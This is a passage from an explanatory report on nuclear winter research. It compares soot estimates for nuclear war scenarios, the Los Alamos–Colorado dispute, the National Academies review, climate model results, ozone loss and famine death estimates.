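| 4,400 of 100 kilotons (United States, Russia and others) | 440 megatons | 150 Tg | 340 tonnes |

Some of these figures vary between publications. The 2008 calculation gave 180 Tg for the 4,400 weapons, but climate modellers have mostly used 150 Tg. The estimate for 250 weapons depends on their yield and falls to 16 Tg with smaller bombs.

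### The targeting behind the table

Soot per kiloton falls by a factor of ten from the first row to the last because Toon and colleagues assumed that each side would hit the most populous areas first. They also spaced the explosions so that the fires never overlapped, so later warheads fall on places with much less to burn than city centres. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, half of the soot would come from the first 510 if the target were China, the first 547 for Russia and the first 661 for the United States. A single submarine carrying 144 warheads could produce about 23 Tg by attacking Chinese cities, or almost 10 Tg by attacking Russian ones.

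In the largest war, Russia and the United States fire 2,200 warheads each, for a total of 4,400. Russia fires 1,000 at the United States and 200 each at France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The United States fires 1,100 each at Russia and China. The scenario shows what the arsenals of the time could have done if both sides had set out to burn cities. It was not meant as a forecast, and no military is known to have such a plan.

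A weakness of the largest scenario is that many of its targets probably have too little fuel for a firestorm. By the 2008 formula, the thousandth American target has about 550 people and 14,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre, or 1.4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The 28 Tg of soot from the 1,000 warheads on the United States implies an average load there of about 2 grams, and the average for all 4,400 warheads is about 3. Both are below the 4 grams needed for a firestorm under the old rule of thumb. Many of these places would probably burn in weaker fires, whose smoke would depend more on sunlight to lift it. The 150 Tg figure assumes that four-fifths of the soot escapes being washed out by rain everywhere, in outer suburbs as well as in city centres.

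Attacks on military and industrial targets can also burn cities. In the late 1980s, Brian Bush, Richard Small and others calculated the smoke from a Soviet attack with 500-kiloton weapons on 3,030 American military bases, refineries, harbours and fuel stores. The modelled attack excluded missile silos and did not target cities as such, but it still destroyed half of the country's urban area. Toon's group converted the 37 Tg of smoke to about 21 Tg of soot, not far below the 28 Tg from the attack on cities that it had simulated itself. Modern warheads are more accurate and less powerful, so an attack on the same targets today would burn less of the surrounding cities.

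### What Los Alamos simulated

The Colorado and Rutgers calculation fixes the height of the smoke in advance. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) calculates the height for the same war by simulating the fireball and the spread of the fire it started. It then puts the resulting smoke into a global climate model.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), by a retired atmospheric scientist from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, describes the Los Alamos group's choices in detail. The group chose a suburb of Atlanta as the target because they had good data on its buildings and vegetation and, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to choose a foreign city. They simulated dry, stable air. To get an upper limit for the soot, they deliberately assumed that all of the burned fuel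 became soot. That is 1,000 grams per kilogram of fuel, 50 times the value Toon's group uses.

The hundred fires emitted about 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than the standard 5 Tg, but most of the smoke stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and the group found no nuclear winter in any of its runs.

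In another set of runs, Reisner and colleagues started with 5 Tg of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres and got much the same cooling as the earlier studies. The climate models therefore agree well enough, and the dispute is about the fire and its smoke.

The Los Alamos figure that people often cite, 0.196 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, is the amount 40 minutes after the explosions. It comes from a run in which rubble smothered part of the fire, and it is 6.2 percent of the 3.158 Tg emitted in that run. The climate results came from a run without rubble, and the climate model could keep lifting the smoke after the fire simulation had stopped. If the 78 percent loss applies to all 3.7 Tg from that run, about 0.8 Tg was still in the air after two months, four times the commonly cited figure.

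### The objections and the replies

In a 2019 comment on the study, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected to its fuel load, wind, dry air and short simulation run. Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered each point, some better than others, in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

The critics calculated that the Atlanta suburb had 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion and 0.91 grams over the whole simulated area. They pointed out that this was less than a tenth of the load in any of the hundred Indian and Pakistani targets, and far too little for a firestorm. The Los Alamos group responded with two new simulations. Raising the load to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 grams increased it about sixfold, to 23.8 Tg for a hundred fires. In both simulations, about 5 to 6 percent of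 the soot was in the stratosphere after 40 minutes. The group said soot rose less than fuel because air could not flow in fast enough to supply the oxygen needed to burn the extra fuel.

This answers the charge that the result came from a poor choice of suburb, at least for the first 40 minutes. If there were 72 grams of fuel per square centimetre across 13 square kilometres under each bomb, there were 936 Tg of fuel in all. The model turned all burned fuel into soot, so 23.8 Tg of soot means that only about 2.5 percent of the fuel had burned when the simulation ended. A real fire would have kept burning. The reply gives reasons to expect little from the remaining fuel but doesn't simulate it, so it doesn't settle how much that fuel would add.

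The critics thought the wind was too strong for a firestorm, but this objection seems to have been a misunderstanding. The reply gave the surface wind speed as 2.4 metres per second, below the limit of 3.6.

The critics objected that Reisner and colleagues had modelled dry air, which left out the heat that condensing vapour releases into the smoke. The team agreed that this needed more research, but noted that moisture would also bring rain, which would wash out soot. The Berkeley plume simulations and the 2026 Hiroshima study have since supported the critics on how this heat lifts smoke, but how much soot the rain would remove is still unresolved.

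The simulation covered 40 minutes, while the fires of the Second World War lasted for hours. The reply was that paper and other thin fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high, while furniture and beams smoulder later under a weaker smoke column. That may be true of a suburb, but it fits poorly with Hiroshima, where the bomb exploded at 8:15 in the morning, the fires took about half an hour to become widespread, and the violent phase ran from about 11:00 to 15:00. In Hamburg the fire peaked two to three hours after the bombing. The simulated fire would have developed faster than a real one because it started at some 400,000 points at once, but 40 minutes still looks too short.

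The Los Alamos group conceded that its original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because concrete buildings burn badly and their rubble would bury much of the fuel. Hess reports that, as of late 2019, Reisner's simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago had not produced a firestorm either. However, the contents of a concrete building can still burn. Engineers who surveyed offices in Kanpur in the early 1990s found that movable contents accounted for 88 percent of the fuel. The argument about rubble is stronger, but no experiment has tested it at the scale of a city.

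The two sides disagree less about the soot factor than they have made it appear. Reisner and colleagues say that their assumed factor of 1,000 grams per kilogram overstates the soot by 10 to 100 times, which implies a factor of 10 to 100 grams. Toon's 20 grams lies within that range. The National Academies committee goes further in Los Alamos's favor, concluding that the Los Alamos smoke would have had a negligible effect on the global climate with soot factors measured in real fires.

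But that conclusion assumes the fire lasts only 40 minutes. At 0.91 grams per square centimetre, the hundred simulated areas of 100 square kilometres together held about 91 Tg of fuel, of which some 4 percent had burned by the end. If all of it eventually burned and left 20 grams of soot per kilogram, the total would be 1.8 Tg, about half of what the simulation emitted. The exaggerated soot factor and the short duration therefore largely offset each other. The Los Alamos result then rests on the low altitude of the smoke, which is also the part that depends most on dry air and a thin fuel load.

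### A third laboratory varies the fuel

Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons design laboratory, came closest to explaining why the two camps disagreed. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, they simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model, varying the amount of fuel and the state of the atmosphere, and then passed the soot to a global model.

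The Livermore simulations showed no effect on the global energy balance when fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, because rain soon cleared the soot. When a hundred fires burned 16 grams at once, like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Los Alamos had simulated something close to the first case, and Colorado and Rutgers had assumed something like the second. Each result is reasonable for the kind of city it assumes. However, the effect on sunlight lasted about four years in the Livermore model, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier models.

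The Livermore group set the emission at 5 Tg per hundred fires to let others compare the results, so this study is not independent support for that figure. The group did not simulate rain removing soot inside the plume, and it assumed what it called a worst case, in which all hundred explosions would cause fires like Hiroshima's and none like Nagasaki's. The study is good evidence about how fuel affects the height of the smoke, but it provides little evidence about how much soot there would be.

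On this evidence, 5 Tg for a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs is possible but high. It requires a firestorm at every target, nearly complete burning and more fuel than surveys of Indian buildings suggest. With half the fuel, and no firestorm from a third of the bombs, the total would be about 1.7 Tg, even if the soot factor is right. A figure of 0.2 Tg is probably too low for attacks on dense city centres, since it requires dry air and a fire that is past its peak within 40 minutes. Reisner has estimated that attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region would be needed to affect the climate significantly. Most wars would probably not reach that number, but India and Pakistan together have enough warheads, 360, to do so.

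### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee had access to classified information on how the government's modellers calculate the particles from a nuclear attack, but it did not give a figure in teragrams for any war or say which laboratory is right. Its report provides scenarios for others to use and lists the weakest inputs.

The four scenarios differ from the earlier ones mainly in their targets. The committee assumed that the attackers would prioritize military targets, most of them outside cities. The last column gives the total yield that the committee assigns to explosions in or next to urban areas.

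| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Yield on cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large exchange (United States–Russia) | 2,000 | 400 | 88 megatons |
| Moderate exchange (United States–China) | 400 | 180 | 84 megatons |
| Regional war (India–Pakistan) | 150 | 20 | 0.4 megatons |
| Demonstration shot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of warheads is a poor guide to how much soot a war would produce. The moderate war involves a fifth as many warheads as the large one, but puts almost the same explosive power on cities, because more of its warheads go there and they are bigger. In Toon's calculation, 100 megatons on American cities produced 28 Tg of soot. At that rate, either of these wars would produce around 25 Tg, a sixth of the standard 150 Tg. Chinese cities would produce more soot for the same yield because they are denser, while the many explosions at or near the ground would produce less because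 their flash does not reach as far. At the rate of the 2007 scenario, the regional war would produce about 1.3 Tg, compared with the 5 Tg usually studied. These are rough conversions that the committee did not make, but they show that changing the targets can reduce the soot by three-quarters or more, even with the same assumptions about fuel and rain.

The National Academies committee also thought it more realistic to assume that states would use about half of their weapons than all of them, because some warheads are in reserve, some missiles and submarines are under maintenance, and an attack or missile defences would destroy others. Leaders might also escalate in steps and stop before the end. The committee's own figure of 2,000 weapons consists of about half the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia plus 500 shorter-range weapons. However, half of the two countries'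 total military stockpiles would be about 4,050, which is close to the 4,400 in Toon's scenario, the largest. Using half the weapons could therefore still mean a war of about that size, unless the reserves stay in storage. The committee warned that the actual number in any of its scenarios could be more than twice as high, or less than half.

The report lists fire and emissions among the largest uncertainties. The committee found that researchers know much less about what could burn in cities and industrial zones than in forests, and that existing fire models cannot properly represent rubble, humidity or terrain in built-up areas. It recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration coordinate better mapping of urban fuel, that researchers measure emissions from burning buildings in the field, and that modellers try a plausible range of starting heights for the smoke instead of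 assuming a single one. It also called for model comparison projects, in which several groups simulate the same war with their own models. Los Alamos and Livermore used different fuel, weather and fires, which makes it hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the models themselves.

A second review is under way at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created the 21-member Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War in December 2024. The panel's report is due in 2027. In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, described the panel as still updating the scientific assessment.

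## What a given amount of soot does to temperature, rain and sunlight

Researchers agree much more about what a given amount of soot would do to the climate than about how much soot a war would produce. For 5 Tg, the most studied amount, the National Academies give a peak global average cooling of 1.4 ± 0.2°C, based on models that simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. The range is narrow partly because all three studies behind it used versions of the same American model, but a separately developed model gave a similar figure of 1.25°C.

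### Following 150 teragrams

The largest of the standard war scenarios, between the United States and Russia, produces 150 Tg of soot. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compares simulations of its effects in two climate models. The newer model, WACCM4, has 66 layers and reaches up to 140 kilometres, compared with 23 layers and 80 kilometres for ModelE, which Robock's group had used for this war in 2007. In both simulations, the soot enters the air over the two countries in mid-May, a few weeks before summer.

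In WACCM4, winds carry the soot over most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week, and after two weeks it is drifting into the Southern Hemisphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which lifts some of it to about 80 kilometres. Parts of the stratosphere warm by more than 100°C and stay that warm for about three years. Because the soot absorbs sunlight, the surface gets only 30 to 40 percent of its normal amount for the first six months in both models.

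Land cools within weeks. In the WACCM4 climate model, nights in Iowa fall below freezing within a week of the war, and only one night in the next two years stays above freezing. The interiors of North America and Eurasia are at least 20°C colder than normal for up to three summers. In the second summer, average temperatures are below freezing as far south as northern Texas. Snow makes the cold worse by reflecting much of the sunlight that gets through the soot.

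Coupe and colleagues measured the growing season as the number of consecutive days without temperatures below freezing. In the year after the war, it is shorter than 50 days across much of the American interior and most of Eastern Europe, and shorter than 25 days everywhere in Russia. The most productive American farmland has fewer than 100 days. In China, only the southeast stays above freezing through the summer.

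Rainfall declines because a cold, dim surface evaporates less water. The soot also warms the air high up, which makes it harder for air near the ground to rise and form rain clouds. The South Asian summer monsoon weakens most because it depends on the land being warmer than the sea, and the land cools faster. In WACCM4 the monsoon collapses and doesn't return for at least seven years. Some deserts, including the Sahara, get more rain than usual.

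The table compares the two simulations with the 5 Tg case that Robock and colleagues ran in ModelE.

| | 150 Tg, WACCM4 | 150 Tg, ModelE | 5 Tg, ModelE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak loss of sunlight at the surface | about 100 W/m² | about 100 W/m² | 15 W/m² |
| Peak global cooling | 9 to 9.5°C | 9 to 9.5°C | 1.25°C |
| Peak loss of rain | 58% | 47% | about 10% |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 6 years |
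| Radius of soot particles | grows to over 1 micrometre | fixed at 0.1 | fixed at 0.1 |

The two models differ mainly in how they treat soot particles. In WACCM4, the newer model, the particles collide and stick together, and after about two years they are large enough to fall out quickly. Ten years after the war, less than 2 Tg of soot is left, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. But each gram of soot absorbs more than twice as much light in WACCM4 as in ModelE, so temperatures are 1 to 2°C lower from the second year to the fifth. By the sixth year, temperatures in both models are about 6°C below normal, and they are rising faster in WACCM4.

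The agreement on peak cooling is good evidence that a model's details matter little with this much soot. But these were the only two comprehensive simulations of a war that produces 150 Tg of soot when Coupe and colleagues published, and Robock worked on both.

Five teragrams of soot is much less than 150, but its effect is large by the standards of recent history. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, the largest of the century in its effect on sunlight, reduced sunlight at the surface by at most 4 watts per square metre, and the effect faded within a couple of years. In the 5 Tg simulation, the loss was still 7 watts per square metre after five years. The simulated cooling was nearly twice the warming of the preceding century, making the world colder than in the Little Ice Age, the cool centuries before industrialization. According to *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following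 a regional nuclear conflict*, growing seasons would be 10 to 40 days shorter for five years.

Farmland cools more than the global average, because land cools two to four times as much as the ocean and the interiors of continents cool most. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to simulate 5 Tg of soot over the Ukraine–Russia border. The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, but Russia cooled by 5°C and the United States by 4°C. Rainfall on mid-latitude cropland fell by about 40 percent, a much larger drop than the global average in the India–Pakistan simulations. The University of Exeter, where some of the researchers work, says the effects lasted about six years.

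### Why thirty times the soot gives seven times the cooling

Soot removes a share of whatever light reaches it, so each additional teragram has less light left to remove. If the soot is spread evenly, the share of sunlight that it lets through is roughly

e^(−k × m / A)

where m is the mass of soot, A is the surface area of the Earth (510 million square kilometres) and k is the light-absorbing area of each gram, about 5.5 square metres in WACCM4. With the sun overhead, the first 5 Tg removes about 5 percent of the light. Going from 145 to 150 Tg removes only about 1 percent more. Scattering and slanting sunlight would change these figures, but dimming would still level off.

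The National Academies used published simulations to fit curves relating dimming, cooling and rainfall to the amount of soot still aloft in the second year. The next table uses those curves and assumes that 70 percent of the soot remains by then, the average for the 5 Tg simulations.

| Soot at the start | Sunlight lost in year two | Peak cooling | Peak loss of rain | Cooling per Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
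| 5 Tg | 10 W/m² | 1.3°C | 7% | 0.27°C |
| 16 Tg | 32 W/m² | 2.8°C | 16% | 0.18°C |
| 37 Tg | 62 W/m² | 5.1°C | 29% | 0.14°C |
| 100 Tg | 105 W/m² | 8.6°C | 48% | 0.09°C |
| 150 Tg | 116 W/m² | 9.7°C | 53% | 0.06°C |

The figures are given to more decimal places than their accuracy justifies. Above 5 Tg, they are based mainly on one climate model, WACCM4. The National Academies also give two sets of coefficients for the temperature curve. The table uses the set that better matches the 1.4°C of cooling reported for 5 Tg. The other set gives 15 to 30 percent less cooling.

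An error in the soot estimate matters most for small wars. Up to about 5 Tg, the dimming is nearly proportional to the soot, so half the soot means about half the cooling. But halving the soot from 150 to 75 Tg would lower the peak cooling only from 9.7 to about 7.6°C.

For small amounts, another effect works in the opposite direction. A thin cloud of soot warms the air less, so it doesn't rise as far, and rain and sinking air remove it sooner. When Robock's group simulated 1 Tg instead of 5, the soot's e-folding time was 3.6 years instead of 6. The cooling after one year was about a fifth as large, in proportion to the soot, but it would also have ended sooner.

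### How long the soot stays, and why the season matters

Models disagree more about the soot's lifetime than about the peak cooling. For 5 Tg, estimates of the e-folding time range from 2–3 years in the Livermore model to 8.7 years in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*. After five years, 14 percent of the soot would remain if the e-folding time were 2.5 years, compared with 56 percent if it were 8.7 years. The longer lifetime could mean several more poor harvests.

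Some of the disagreement arises because the simulation with the 8.7-year lifetime left out particle growth, and some because the models' atmospheres extend to different heights. Soot that can rise higher takes longer to come down. Surface cooling also keeps the soot up longer, because it weakens the slow circulation that carries stratospheric air back down.

Self-lofting depends on sunlight, so the month and place of a war affect how high its smoke rises. India and Pakistan are far enough south for strong sun all year, and one study of a war between them found that the starting season made little difference. Smoke over Russia or the northern United States gets much less sun in January than in May. In the 150 Tg simulation, soot disappeared faster in each of the first few northern winters, when air sinks over the North Pole and no sunlight heats the soot there.

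The Canadian study *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated a winter war that released between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia on 1 January. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year. With 24 Tg, the world was about 0.6°C colder in the first two months and again in years 6 to 15, whereas the National Academies' curve implies a peak cooling of nearly 4°C for that amount. With 12 Tg, the first summer was 0.4°C warmer than normal.

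In the Canadian model, each teragram of soot still in the air blocked 2.9 to 3.6 watts of sunlight per square metre that summer, slightly more than the 2.7 that the National Academies derived from other models. But most of the soot stayed low, where rain could remove it. Cheung and colleagues think that the warm, sooty air also radiated heat down to the ground and made up for the lost sunlight.

In a public review of *Unexpected land-surface warming*, Robock asked whether soot could realistically linger in the upper troposphere without rising or raining out. A second reviewer doubted the explanation for the warm summer, because the loss of sunlight was at least twice as large as the extra heat from above. The model has a low upper boundary and represents the stratosphere coarsely, so the warming may well be an error. Even so, few groups have simulated amounts between 5 and 150 Tg, and it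 would be useful to know whether soot also disappears so quickly in other models after a January war.

Even in the 150 Tg simulations, which had the most cooling, parts of Scandinavia were warmer than normal in the first winter. Yook, Stone and colleagues (2026) found in *Northern Hemisphere wintertime stratospheric circulation response to smoke injection* that soot heats only the tropical and subtropical stratosphere in the first month. The temperature contrast with the dark pole strengthens the polar vortex, the ring of winds around the Arctic in winter, and a stronger vortex brings mild Atlantic air over northern Eurasia. A milder winter would do little for crops that grow in summer.

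### Why the cold outlasts the soot

The top layer of soil stores about as much heat per degree as 1 metre of seawater. The upper ocean, which wind keeps well mixed, is about 70 metres deep on average. If both lost 10 watts per square metre and nothing offset the loss, the soil would cool by one degree in about five days and the ocean layer in about eleven months. But a surface gives off less heat as it cools, so the cooling slows and eventually stops, in less than a month on land and after roughly a decade in the upper ocean.

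The lowest global temperatures come two to three years after the darkest period because the ocean at first releases stored heat, which softens the cold, especially near coasts. Later the ocean reabsorbs heat and the newly formed sea ice reflects sunlight, which slows the recovery. In WACCM4, sunlight is back to normal ten years after the 150 Tg war, but the world stays 0.5 to 1°C colder for up to 15 years. In one simulation of a 5 Tg war, the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years. A few researchers have suggested that a large enough war could expand the ice for a century or more, but few studies have examined the ocean's response.

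### Particles and clouds

Physicists know very well how light passes through air containing particles of known size and composition, but they have no good measurements of smoke from a burning city. Most simulations also leave out the organic matter in that smoke. Two groups added 15 Tg of organic matter to the usual 5 Tg of soot, and the loss of sunlight in the first year grew by a further 20 percent in one model and 75 percent in the other. Organic matter also makes the particles clump and fall sooner, so it could make the first year darker and the recovery earlier.

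The other uncertainty is how clouds would respond. They reflect and trap so much energy that a small change in them could noticeably strengthen or weaken the cooling. Most estimates suggest that their response would strengthen the cooling if the soot is in the stratosphere. If much of the soot stays lower down, it can change how clouds form and how long they last, and the National Academies consider the net effect highly uncertain.

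### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Stratospheric ozone absorbs about 90 percent of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that causes most sunburn. Soot destroys ozone mainly by warming the air, which speeds up the reactions that break ozone down. The warming also lets more water vapour into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits it into fragments that attack ozone. Fireballs and fires add nitrogen oxides, and burning cities release chlorine and bromine, all of which also destroy ozone.

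Estimates of how much of the world's ozone would be lost after an India–Pakistan war with 5 Tg of soot range from about 12 to 40 percent. The lowest estimate comes from *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026), presented at the European Geosciences Union meeting in May. In their model, the stratosphere warmed by more than 50°C and the smoke stayed up for over four years. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 16 Tg, three times as much soot, destroyed about the same amount of ozone. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports Zhuo's explanation that air rises more strongly in the tropics and carries the smoke higher. Ultraviolet levels rose by up to 30 percent even in tropical areas.

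Observations suggest that ozone loss of roughly this size is plausible. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 destroyed an estimated 3 to 5 percent of the ozone over southern mid-latitudes. According to the National Academies, scaling that up to 5 Tg would give a loss of 10 to 25 percent at those latitudes, and more if city smoke contains a larger share of soot. The 40 percent estimate comes from a simulation that added chlorine, bromine and reactions on organic smoke particles, which most earlier work had left out.

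Soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so a large enough war first reduces the amount reaching the ground and raises it only later. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the timing from existing simulations. After 5 Tg of soot, UV-B at the surface starts to rise within the first year and peaks in the second, at 20 percent above normal in one simulation and 55 percent in another. After 150 Tg, it falls by about 90 percent within six months because so little light gets through. The ozone layer recovers more slowly than the sky clears, so by the eighth or ninth year UV-B is about 40 percent above normal. The National Academies give a rise of only 10 to 20 percent for the same simulation, perhaps because they count a wider band of ultraviolet light.

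The direct harm to people from ultraviolet light would be small compared with the other effects of a nuclear war. Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the 10 to 15 years after the 5 Tg war, and 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. The highest figure is about the number of people skin cancer killed worldwide in 2000. After 150 Tg, the dark years would prevent more of these deaths than the later ultraviolet peak would cause, about 16,000 over the century. These estimates assume the population of 2000, no deaths from the war or famine, and no change in how much time people spend outdoors.

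The timing of the strongest ultraviolet light may matter more for farming. After a 5 Tg war, it would reach crops when temperatures were near their lowest. After a 150 Tg war, it would come as fields were becoming warm enough to plant again. Xu and colleagues did not estimate how much this would reduce harvests.

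## From cold to famine: how deaths are estimated

Climate models only predict temperature, rain and sunlight. To estimate deaths from these, researchers also need a crop model, a record of what each country grows and eats, and assumptions about how people would behave. In all but the largest wars, those assumptions affect the estimate as much as the weather does.

The best-known estimates are over two billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and over five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both come from *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), by Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues. The study uses the Colorado and Rutgers soot estimates, which are the higher ones in the dispute. It covers 5, 16, 27, 37 and 47 Tg of soot from wars between India and Pakistan, and 150 Tg from a war between the United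 States and Russia.

### From weather to harvest

Every simulated war starts on 15 May. The average temperature over the world's cropland falls by up to 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 Tg. Xia and colleagues used the simulated weather to model the growth of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on a grid of squares a few hundred kilometres wide.

Cold does much of its damage by keeping crops from ripening. A plant ripens once it has accumulated enough warmth, which agronomists measure in degree-days above a minimum temperature. Suppose a maize variety needs 1,300 degree-days above 10°C. In a season that averages 20°C, it accumulates 10 a day and ripens in 130 days. At 18°C it needs 163 days, and an autumn frost may kill it first. At 12°C it would need 650 days, so it would produce no ripe grain.

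With 5 Tg of soot, the simulated crops yield 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. That is a larger loss than in any single year since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began its records in 1961. With 47 Tg the loss reaches 50 percent, and with 150 Tg it is about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

The model leaves out most crops other than these four, so the team assumed that a country's vegetables, fruit and roots would suffer the same percentage loss as its grain and soybeans. This may exaggerate the damage, since potatoes and beets tolerate cold better than maize does. The team also used the spring wheat result for winter wheat, which probably understates the damage because winter wheat is in the field during the coldest months.

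### Fish, animals and feed grain

The sea cools less than the land, so fish catches fall less than harvests. Growth of the plankton that fish depend on falls by 3 percent with 5 Tg and 37 percent with 150 Tg. But wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, and even much heavier fishing could not replace the lost grain.

Farm animals matter far more, because they eat most of the world's maize and soybeans. Xia and colleagues compared three ways in which people might respond:

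- Farmers keep their animals and go on feeding them grain.
- People eat half of the feed grain, and farmers raise fewer animals on the other half.
- Farmers slaughter all their animals in the first year, and people eat half of the feed grain.

The published death totals assume the second response, which leads to the fewest deaths. They also assume that people consume the vegetable oil and alcohol that would have become biofuel. In two extra runs for 150 Tg, people also eat half or all of the food that households now throw away, about a fifth of the total.

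### Counting the people without food

The food accounts start from FAO data for 2010, when farmers and fishers supplied 2,855 kilocalories per person per day, including wasted food. To represent an end to trade, the team scaled each country's supply of each food by the ratio of the country's production to its use of that food. It assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, then calculated how many people the second year's production could support.

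Within each country, food goes to as many people as it can keep alive and working, at a world average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. This rule has a precedent in *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, a 1980s study of 15 countries. The table shows the results for the second livestock response. Changes in food are for the second year, and "trade as before" means countries keep importing and exporting as they did in 2010.

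| Soot | Calories from main crops and sea fish | Calories from all food, no trade | People without food, no trade | People without food, trade as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | −7% | +14% | 255 million | 4 million |
| 16 Tg | −23% | −6% | 926 million | 626 million |
| 27 Tg | −33% | −17% | 1,426 million | 1,162 million |
| 37 Tg | −41% | −28% | 2,081 million | 1,861 million |
| 47 Tg | −48% | −37% | 2,512 million | 2,353 million |
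| 150 Tg | −82% | −77% | 5,341 million | 5,321 million |

The "two billion" and "five billion" figures come from the 37 Tg and 150 Tg rows, respectively. If people also ate everything that households waste, the 150 Tg figure would be 5,081 million. These totals assume the 2010 population of 6.7 billion in the countries studied, so the largest war leaves about 80 percent of people without food. They do not account for the lower demand for food after that war directly kills 360 million people.

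Each of these figures is calculated by counting one death for every ration that a country lacks, not by simulating how people would die. This method overstates deaths when the shortage is small. If American farmers keep feeding grain to their animals after a 16 Tg war, the country has about 90 percent of the food it needs, and the study's estimate is 31 million deaths. If that food were shared equally, everyone would be about 10 percent short, which most people could survive for a long time.

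In a severe shortage, the rule has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate of deaths. A 77 percent cut in calories leaves about 650 kilocalories per person per day worldwide, far below the study's average of 1,145 for a body at rest. If everyone received an equal share, nearly everyone would eventually die. Giving some people full rations, as the rule assumes, would keep about 1.4 billion alive. Few governments could enforce such a division, so the rule is optimistic at 150 Tg.

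### The United States, step by step

The American result for 37 Tg shows how the calculation works. The United States had 312 million people in 2010, and the study's tables imply that its food supply was about 1.66 times what they needed to stay alive and working.

1. Suppose the United States stops trading and its people eat half of the feed grain. With a normal harvest, food from crops alone would be about 1.86 times the 2010 supply, because the country grows so much animal feed and exports so much grain.
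2. The war cuts the harvest by 81 percent. That leaves 1.86 × 0.19, or about 0.35 of the 2010 supply.
3. Animals raised on grass and the remaining feed add about 0.05, for a total of 0.40.
4. Multiplying by 1.66 gives 0.66, so the country can feed 66 percent of its people.
5. About 205 million people eat, and 107 million get nothing.

With a normal harvest, the first step would give the United States about three times the food it needs, so the country could lose well over half of its crops before anyone had to starve. Interpolating between the study's scenarios puts the point at which food runs short at about 14 Tg of soot if farmers go on feeding all of the feed grain to animals, and at about 30 Tg if people eat half of it. Eating half of the feed grain therefore roughly doubles the amount of soot the country can withstand before it runs short.

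### Which countries run short

The next table gives the number of people without food in five countries, in millions, again assuming that there is no trade and that people eat half of the feed grain.

| Country (population) | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 27 Tg | 37 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (312) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 107 | 203 | 307 |
| China (1,367) | 0 | 468 | 758 | 991 | 1,088 | 1,361 |
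| Russia (144) | 0 | 71 | 111 | 124 | 125 | 142 |
| Australia (22) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Zealand (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the two countries most likely to lead in AI, China is much more exposed than the United States. China's food supply in 2010 was only about 1.1 times its need, so it runs short at roughly 7 Tg. Russia had slightly more to spare, but its main farmland is so far north that the harvest collapses between 5 and 16 Tg, and it runs short at around 10 Tg. These thresholds are rough interpolations, but the gap between China and the United States is too wide to be explained by the method alone. At 150 Tg, however, both China and the United States could feed less than 2 percent of their people.

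Nearly half of the two billion people without food in the 37 Tg case are Chinese. None are Indian or Pakistani, even though those are the countries at war, because both are far enough south to keep most of their harvest in the model. The study leaves out blast damage, fallout and broken supply chains, which, according to the study, would probably have the largest effects in the warring countries. Its estimate for the United States also assumes that no warhead hits the country.

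Australia can feed everyone in all six scenarios. Without trade, wheat would provide almost half of its calories, and its simulated wheat often grows better in cooler weather. The result is less certain than the row of zeros makes it look. Australia's simulated production falls by 21 percent with 16 Tg but rises by 7 percent with 27 Tg and 36 percent with 47 Tg. These erratic changes may be partly due to chance, because the team ran each scenario above 5 Tg only once.

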